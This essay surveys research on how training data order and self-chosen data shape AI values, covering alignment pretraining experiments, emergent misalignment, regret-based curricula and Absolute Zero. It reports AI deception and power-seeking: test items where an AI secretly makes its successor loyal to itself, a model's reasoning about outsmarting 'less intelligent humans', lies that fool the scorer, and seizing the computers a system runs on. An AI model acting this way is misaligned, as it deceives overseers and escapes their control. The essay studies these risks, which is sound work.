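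Children hear simple speech long before they read an encyclopedia, but most human-inspired training orders, such as short sentences first, have given language models no consistent benefit. The BabyLM challenge, a research competition, tests ideas of this kind on models limited to 10 million or 100 million words of training text, because a person needs at most about 100 million to reach a native level.

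Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, used a network to determine the order of training documents. They first trained a model on 10 million words in random order. They then scored each document by how closely the change it would produce in the network's weights matched the changes other documents would produce. Typical documents get a high score and odd ones a low score. Finally, they sorted the documents by score and trained 84 new models, covering two kinds of network, three collections of text and 14 orders.

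Their orders often beat random order. On the standard collection, one of them raised the average accuracy of the first kind of network from 46.6% to 55.3%, but that of the second only from 54.1% to 55.4%. Whether the scores went up or down during training didn't consistently matter, though a developer who thinks of a curriculum as a path from easy to hard would expect it to matter a great deal.

Schoenegger and colleagues compared training orders that went through all the text in every pass with orders that moved from one kind of text to the next and didn't return, as a child does when moving up through school. The orders that didn't return did worse overall, and two of them scored 3 to 5 points below random order on the second kind of network. This may be because networks often forget what they have stopped practising. But they trained only one model for each combination, and the tests measured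 grammar and simple reasoning, not values.

### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

Ordinary web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether pretraining on these descriptions makes a model more inclined to do the same later, when somebody tells it that it is an AI. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better text.

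The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read the ordinary text.
- The filtered model read the same text without the documents that a keyword filter had flagged, about 9% of the total. The filter looked for mentions of AI, and for robots or other intelligent machines in a bad light.
- The third model read the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
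- The fourth read the ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well, often after considering the alternative.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million extra documents, which included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from material on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one example, an AI designing its own successor can make it adopt the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. The researchers generated extra documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so that they could check whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

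The baseline model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. The model with extra accounts of bad behaviour chose it 51% of the time, and the model with accounts of good behaviour 9%. On the textbook questions, the good accounts reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, so their effect wasn't limited to situations the model had read about. The bad accounts made no difference on those questions.

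Adding good examples did much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues think filtering alone was less effective because a model trained on no text about AI in difficult situations may learn little about how an AI should act in them. Their models lost 2 to 4 points on average on standard tests of ability, which is a small loss if it holds for larger models.

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, without any instruction about how to behave, the baseline model chose the bad action 35% of the time and the model with good accounts 13%. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 22, so about 60% of it remained. When the researchers told the models "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to how they had questioned them before post-training, the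 rates were 41% and 12%, and about 80% of the gap remained.

Post-training made the best model slightly worse, raising its score from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, most of which were about refusing to help people do harm, while the test questions are about AI systems that deceive or seek power.

### Early text or late text

These results show that text can influence a model's later choices, but the fourth model was trained on the good accounts from beginning to end. Tice and colleagues therefore trained more models, some with the extra documents only in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of training before post-training, and others with them only in an additional billion tokens after midtraining, about the last 1%. The table gives the share of bad choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column is for models given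 no prompt about how to behave.

| Extra text | When the model read it | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good behaviour | Last 1% only | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad behaviour | Last 1% only | 74% | 46% |

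Before post-training, text that came late in training had more effect than the same kind of text spread throughout training, even though the models with late text had read only a tenth as much of it. This strongly supports shaping a model's data but weakens the case for shaping it early.

Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. After post-training, whether this holds depends on the prompt. Adding the good accounts only in midtraining gave about 73% of the improvement from adding them throughout when the prompt told the model it is an AI assistant, and about half when there was no such prompt. Adding them only in the last 1% is a better example of capturing most of the benefit, because it gave over 90% of the improvement in both cases.

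Reading the good accounts throughout did give the lowest rates after post-training, including on the textbook questions. This could be a small advantage of starting early, or the result of reading ten times as much text. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't include the case that would correspond to a childhood, in which a model reads the good accounts at the beginning and only ordinary text afterwards.

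The models that read accounts of bad behaviour gave odder results. After post-training, the one that read them throughout was at 27%, better than the baseline model's 35%, while those that read them only late were at 45% and 46%. Research on toxic text suggests one possible explanation, that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But the model that read the accounts throughout had already improved a lot early in midtraining, before any post-training, while still reading them at the same rate. The researchers couldn't explain this. They trained each model only once, since each took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so chance may have played some part.

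*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead varied when the interventions began. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on safe text. For the other three, the researchers added new material to the safe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. This material consisted of harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, and requests for harmful help that end in a refusal.

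The models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest in ordinary use, both before and after instruction training. The model that had read only safe text was the least safe before instruction training. The researchers then trained the models a little more on maths problems, which can make a model refuse less even though they are unrelated to safety. After that, the models that started at 0% or 20% did best. The model that started at 20% did well in every case, although it had read a fifth less safety material than the one that started at 0%.

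An early start was best for helping a search method avoid harmful text. For some models, the researchers had also scattered a warning marker through harmful documents, so that the model learned to expect the marker near harmful content. The search method could then drop any possible continuation that made the marker likely. The model trained with the markers from the beginning also had internal representations of safe and harmful text that were easier to tell apart. Early material therefore seems to give a model a clearer concept of harm, though the model may not act on it. Turner gives early text a similar role in his diamond story. As in the other experiment, all the safety material continued to the end of pretraining once it had started.

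### How much a choice between two options can show

These experiments measure something less than values. A model answering Tice and colleagues' questions at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the baseline's 45% is close to guessing and may show only that a small model has no settled idea of what an AI would do. The late accounts of bad behaviour clearly taught the models a preference, raising the rate to 67% and 74%.

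The right answer was also fairly obvious. The researchers checked the questions with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they asked what a misaligned AI would choose. They take this as a sign that the questions are valid. It also means that a model can recognize the right answer and still give whichever answer it is prompted to give. Picking the honest option in one sentence, when honesty doesn't interfere with any goal the model is pursuing, doesn't show that the model would be honest during a long task in which lying would help.

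Two of the side experiments suggest that the models learned a narrow lesson, whereas a child taught to be good should behave well in more than one kind of situation. In one, the researchers replaced the extra documents with fiction, including versions of classic novels in which a character has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which resemble the test questions. This may partly be because fiction has fewer sentences about the AI. In the other, the extra documents barely changed the models' answers on a test of the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality.

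Tice and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say that their models are too weak for more realistic tests.

### Later training that could undo the lesson

Some researchers think that pretraining has more lasting effects than any later training. In 2025 Ji and colleagues reported that language models resist further training and tend to revert to their pretraining behavior, a property the team called elasticity. The effect seems to grow with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. If so, early text would matter more as models grow, and the effects of post-training would be superficial and easily lost.

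Tice and colleagues tested whether their own models would drift back towards their pretraining behaviour. After post-training, they trained the models on about 1.9 million more conversations of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, with no safety content. The rates of bad choices stayed about where post-training had left them. That is reassuring for the model with good accounts and mildly surprising for the baseline, which should have got worse if models were elastic. One experiment of this size, on fairly small models, is not enough to refute the idea.

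No pretraining recipe consistently protected the models against deliberately bad training. The researchers trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Earlier work had shown that narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect. One that had been pretrained on the good accounts recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

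A smaller experiment had a more discouraging result even with harmless training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, more compassionate towards animals, a value that ordinary safety training mostly ignores. They trained it on about 3,000 artificial documents that resembled institutional reports and described organisations that got better results by taking animal welfare into account. The documents never told the model to care about animals.

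The model trained on documents scored 77% on 26 open-ended questions about animals, graded by another model, while a model trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the documents contained 5.1 million tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. But the effect of training on the documents did extend to compassion for people, which the documents hadn't covered.

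The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 5,000 examples, the advantage from the documents had disappeared. The paper's list of contributions describes the gains as surviving later training, which doesn't fit this result.

Tice and colleagues added at least 500 million tokens of documents, about a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used, and the effect survived later training on two million conversations. The amount of text may explain why this effect lasted and the other didn't, but the methods also differed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small set of additional parameters instead of the whole network, and such a change may be easier to undo. Neither group tried reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Byrnes expects to end the influence of pretraining text.

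Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that documents like theirs may need explicit measures to preserve their effect through later training. The simplest would be to mix the documents into each new stage. That might well work, but the model would then be kind to animals because of the repeated training, and its early experience would matter much less.

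## What happens when the learner chooses its own data

Developers can mix documents about animal welfare into every stage of training only as long as they decide what each stage contains. Parents gradually lose that control over a child's experience as the child learns to look away, reach and crawl. A designer who lets a system direct its own learning in the same way chooses a rule the system uses to find its own experience. That rule might lead the system back to situations that support its early values or away from them, and the designer has to work out which before the system starts choosing its own data.

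### Events that infants can half predict

Infants who can't yet crawl still choose their data by looking away. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested what makes them look away. They showed seven- and eight-month-olds short animations in which a screen rose and fell in front of a toy, such as a fire truck. The chance that the toy was there when the screen fell stayed the same within each animation but varied between animations, from 0% to 100%. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for more than a second.

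To measure how surprising each event was, the researchers used a model that counts what has happened so far and starts as if it had already seen each outcome once. If the toy has appeared ten times in a row, the model gives it an 11 in 12 chance of appearing again. The surprise of an event, in bits, is:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the event)

An eleventh appearance of the toy carries about 0.13 bits of surprise, and a missing toy about 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away at events with very low or very high surprise, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, which is a probability of 42%.

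The effect was small in this experiment. The team estimated that an event two standard deviations more or less surprising than average made an infant about 23% more likely to look away, and the result was barely statistically significant. The effect was much stronger in a second experiment, which used three boxes with a different toy in each.

An average can also mislead, because if half the infants liked simple events and half liked surprising ones, the group would seem to prefer the middle. Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin checked for this in *Rich analysis and rational models* by estimating a separate curve for each infant, and found the same preference for the middle within individuals.

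The researchers deliberately avoided faces and other special stimuli, so this preference seems to be general and to contain no information about any particular subject. It could still produce a curriculum. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* discusses the possibility that learners prefer sources that offer slightly more information than they have already learned. If so, the same preference would lead an infant to harder material as the old became predictable.

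### A reward for getting better at predicting

Middling surprise is an imperfect guide to what an infant can learn. Every coin toss carries one bit of surprise, close to the level the infants preferred, but after a few tosses there is nothing more to learn. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* argues that preferences for novel, surprising or moderately complex things aren't enough for efficient learning. A child who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck watching the pattern of raindrops.

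In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed a rule that avoids this trap by rewarding a learner for improving. Their robot predicts what its sensors will register after each action, and records how wrong it was. It sorts its experiences into groups of similar situations and compares its errors over time within each group:

learning progress = average error a little while ago − average error now

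The robot receives this difference as its reward and mostly chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most of it. Here is an example with made-up errors:

| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching raindrops | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hitting a rattle | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

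A learner rewarded for surprise would watch the raindrops, and one rewarded for accurate predictions would stare at the wall. A learner rewarded for progress hits the rattle until it has almost mastered that toy and gains only 0.01 at a time. It then moves on to the blocks, where it progresses faster, without anyone having specified that order.

Oudeyer and his colleagues tried the rule on a robot dog on a baby's play mat, with toys it could bite or bash. The robot's behaviour was disorganised at first. It then concentrated for a time on one kind of action at a time, and eventually it bit the toy it could bite and bashed the one it could bash.

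The robot's curriculum comes from its reward, so learning-progress curiosity is a poor example of experience replacing reward. It does show that a short reward rule can do much of a curriculum designer's work. But the rule only determines how the learner becomes competent, not what the competence is for. A learner could make as much progress learning to pick locks as learning first aid.

This kind of curiosity could even weaken a value the system already has. A learner that follows its own progress will stop practising whatever it has mastered, including honest dealing, because it is no longer improving at it, and neural networks often forget what they stop practising.

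### Turning curiosity off

Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AGI may need a curiosity drive only early in training. He gives the example of a system trying to invent a better solar cell. It has learned that investigating surprises helps with solar cells, so it behaves as if it were curious although nothing rewards it for curiosity itself. Its developers could then probably turn the drive off.

Byrnes is less sure how curiosity works in people. People sometimes dislike being confused, which suggests a drive to make fewer prediction errors. But they don't spend all day in a dark room, where they would make very few.

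If the developers turn off the curiosity drive, the system's other wants determine what data it seeks. In Byrnes's example, the system wants a better solar cell, so it investigates materials and light. That aim must have come from another reward or from imitation, because curiosity alone would have produced a skilled system with no particular aim. If the developers leave the drive on, it will compete with everything else the system values for as long as the system keeps learning. So the developers have to install the intended value while curiosity is still active, and make that value strong enough to direct the system's learning afterwards.

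### Choosing levels by regret

A separate program can choose the data instead, with a goal in mind. In regret-based environment design, a teacher program picks or builds the game levels on which a learner trains, and looks for those on which the learner has the most regret:

regret on a level = best score that any way of playing could get there − the learner's score

Like learning progress, choosing levels by regret avoids both the trivial and the impossible. If a wall surrounds the prize, the best possible score is zero, so the regret is also zero and the teacher chooses another level. A teacher that looked for the learner's lowest scores would keep choosing that level. Unlike learning progress, regret depends on a score, so the curriculum serves a particular goal.

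Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether this makes a learner less likely to end up with the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Their main example resembles the maze game that Langosco's team used, in which a mouse has to find cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. On average, a mouse that looks for the cheese scores 1, and a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99. Training may well stop within 0.01 of the best possible score, so it could produce either mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after release, the second mouse will score about 0.1.

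Their first theorem generalises this. Training for a high average score can produce a system that pursues the wrong goal if the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best score. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

The second theorem concerns a learner trained to make its *largest* regret as small as possible. If training comes within some margin of this ideal, the learner will score within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the levels. The corner-seeking mouse can't satisfy this condition, because its regret is 1 in every maze where the cheese isn't in the corner. The teacher will keep choosing those mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese. The designer doesn't have to know in advance that the mouse might confuse cheese with corners, whereas the researchers who repaired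 the CoinRun agent knew what it might confuse.

The theorems describe ideal training, so the team also ran experiments in small grid worlds. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, though some still failed at times.

This is one of the better ideas for an automatic curriculum that protects a goal, but it rests on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. The first is that the reward is reliable on the rare levels that matter. That is true for cheese, but for honesty, a level might be a conversation in which a lie would go unnoticed. The method finds situations in which the learner does badly according to the score, so if the lie also fools whatever does the scoring, the learner gets the best possible score, the regret is zero, and the teacher has no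 reason to choose that conversation.

The second assumption is that the learner can train on the telltale levels once the teacher finds them. But some situations may exist only after release, such as a real opportunity to take control of the computers the system runs on. A simulation might stand in for them if the system can't tell the difference.

A teacher that chooses levels by regret can also get stuck, much as curiosity can get stuck on raindrops. Suppose that on some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse gets a single try. Practice can't help it guess right more than half the time. If its regret is highest on these levels, the teacher will offer nothing else. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning then stops, even where the learner could still improve. The paper describes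 a stricter objective that keeps the limit on the worst regret while the learner goes on improving on other levels, and an algorithm that kept learning in the paper's tests.

### A model that sets its own problems

A system can also be its own teacher. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that invents programming puzzles and then solves them. Every puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Training goes like this:

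1. The model looks at a few earlier puzzles and proposes a new program and input.
2. A computer runs the program. It rejects any program that has errors, isn't safe, or gives different outputs on different runs.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle several times, and the computer checks its answers. Correct answers earn a reward.
4. The model also earns a reward for having proposed the puzzle, equal to the share of attempts that failed. If every attempt failed, the reward is zero.

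The model gets a reward of 0.75 for proposing a puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. This is close to the infants' preference for the middle of the range, but it favours harder puzzles.

The researchers report that the resulting model did better overall on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero" in the title refers to the number of such problems the method uses. The method still relies on a huge amount of human text because it starts from a pretrained model.

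The researchers were worried when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while devising a difficult puzzle, wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart other machines and "less intelligent humans". Nothing in the reward concerned people. The model may have been imitating AI characters in fiction, which it probably encountered in pretraining, and one passage of text doesn't show that it acted on this aim. But the episode illustrates how quickly developers lose track of what is in the training data, because the model writes its own problems and the computer checks only whether the code runs.

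Self-set problems work well here because running the program shows whether an answer is correct. Similarly, Pope said in his AXRP interview that AI systems have overtaken people fastest in games such as chess and Go, because the rules determine who won. A system can generate games endlessly and train on the better ones. When nobody can tell which of two results is better, neither people nor the training process can improve the system much further.

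Pope finds this reassuring, because it also limits how far a system's abilities can outrun people's ability to supervise it. He adds that the right values are often easier to identify than the technical solution. Everybody knows that a molecular factory shouldn't take people apart for materials, even though nobody knows which proteins would build one. That seems right for extreme cases, but no program can check subtler ones, such as whether a progress report was slightly misleading. A system that sets its own problems could therefore improve its coding for months while getting no correction on honesty.

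### A fixed controller for a system that learns

If neither the developer nor the learner's current wants should choose the data, a built-in controller could. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose one in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They point out that engineers now collect the data, write the rewards and order the training stages, and that the model learns essentially nothing once it is in use. They want the system to do the engineers' work itself.

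Their design has three parts, including Systems A and B. System A learns by observing, as an infant does when it gets better at telling human faces apart, and System B learns by acting, as when an infant learns to walk. System A can give System B a simplified picture of the world and a curiosity signal, and System B can turn the eyes or move the body to get System A better data.

System M decides which of the other two systems learns, when, and from what. It monitors a few simple signals, not raw sights and sounds, and opens or closes connections in response. Some signals reflect the state of the system's knowledge, such as uncertainty or prediction error. Others indicate things that mattered to the species, such as a face or a looming shape, and others come from the body, such as pain or tiredness. During sleep, for example, System M would shut off the senses and let the other two systems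 learn from replayed memories.

System M itself doesn't learn. Dupoux and colleagues describe it as a fixed table, supplied by evolution, that determines when to explore, plan or act. People do change how they learn, for instance by going to school, but the researchers argue that a fixed rule such as "attend to someone who is pointing or looking at you" can make such changes possible.

They expect a computer to develop System M by simulating many lives, rather than anyone writing it by hand. Each simulated creature would start with its own settings for all three systems, learn for a lifetime, and receive a score at the end. The best settings would carry over to the next generation. Only the score and the simulated environments would come from people. Since each lifetime provides one data point, this would take millions of simulated lives. The paper presents a design but no working system,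 and its authors think fully autonomous learners of this breadth are probably decades away.

Under this proposal, the designer no longer writes the data or the reward within a lifetime, but still has to specify values through the score at the end of each life, which is an infrequent reward function. Evolution selected animals for reproduction and produced creatures that pursue food, play and exploration, sometimes to the point of addiction. Dupoux and colleagues list this among the risks and call it alignment hacking. They also accept that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. They suggest that developers may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it.

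A fixed controller would be fairly simple to inspect, but auditors would also have to examine the learner, because the same rule can lead to different choices. Under a rule such as "Learn about whatever you are uncertain of", the data a system chooses will depend on what it already knows.

### When a system curates its own training

Pope told AXRP that his research focuses on this kind of stability. He imagines a system that repeatedly improves itself by choosing its own training data, running experiments or refining its own design, and asks how anyone could be sure that its values won't change by accident.

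He proposes comparing the system's behaviour before and after each round, without deciding beforehand what to look for. A program would hold many conversations with both versions and sort them into clusters by content. If 80% of the conversations in a cluster praising geese come from the new version, the training has apparently made the system fonder of geese, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Another model could read thousands of such differences and flag the alarming ones, such as an increased interest in gaining power.

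This would catch changes that nobody anticipated, but only if they show up in the sampled conversations. It could also miss small changes that add up. If each round weakened some habit by 1%, no comparison between consecutive versions would look alarming, but after 50 rounds the habit would have only about 60% of its original strength. The developers would need to compare each version with both the previous version and the first.

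Pope also thinks current language models have an advantage over brains here. A person can adopt a different morality just by thinking about moral philosophy, with no outward sign, whereas a language model's parameters change only when developers train it, on inputs and outputs they can read. A system that learned continually from its own thoughts would lose that advantage.

Choosing one's own data can protect a value too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for AXRP, gave the example of people who want to eat well and keep Oreos away from themselves because they know they would crave them. In Pope's shard theory explanation, one shard arranges the surroundings so that another, which the sight of an Oreo would activate, stays inactive. An honest system might likewise turn down work that rewards lying, but only if its honesty is already strong and it can foresee how the work would affect that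 honesty.

A toy model from probability theory shows why the state of the system at the handover matters. A bag holds six white marbles, which stand for honest habits, and four black ones. Someone draws a marble at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats, so each draw makes that colour more likely next time. Across many such bags the average share of white stays at 60%, but each bag settles at its own share, and in about one bag in four black ends up in the majority. If each bag instead starts with 600 white and 400 black marbles, which represents the same initial leaning with much more experience behind it, nearly every bag ends up close to 60% white.

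Now suppose that every black draw adds two black marbles and every white draw adds one white marble. In the long run, almost all the marbles will be black, whatever was in the bag at the start. A larger early stock of white marbles only delays this. The first version resembles Turner's expectation that early values reinforce themselves, and the second resembles Byrnes's expectation that the reward eventually overrides them. Real learners are more complicated, partly because they can foresee how a reward would change their values and avoid it.

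### What the designer has to settle first

Suppose that a designer wants a system to stay honest after it starts choosing its own data. Before the handover, the designer would have to settle at least four things:

1. **How to score honesty.** The score has to be right in the rare situations where a lie would pay and nobody would notice. Regret needs such a score, and so does a simulated evolution. Learning progress doesn't use one, so it can't favour honesty over skilful lying.
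2. **Which situations the system can reach.** They have to include some in which honesty differs from its substitutes, such as telling people what they like to hear. No rule for choosing data can select a situation that isn't available.
3. **When to hand over.** By then the system should have a concept of honesty that is more than a crude stand-in, and enough experience behind the value for it to influence what the system chooses next.
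4. **What the system can't change.** This includes the selection rule, the reward, and some regular practice at being honest, since a curious system will drop that practice once it becomes easy.

The first is the hardest, and a designer who managed it would already have much of the reward function that shaping experience was supposed to make unnecessary. The designer might avoid it by keeping more control, for example by letting the system choose freely from a library that people have checked. Parents do something similar when they childproof a room and let the child play with anything in it. But people can't check everything an advanced system might usefully learn from, so the system would learn less than one that could look anywhere. A library also isn't enough for a system that learns by acting in the world, because its actions keep producing data that nobody has checked.
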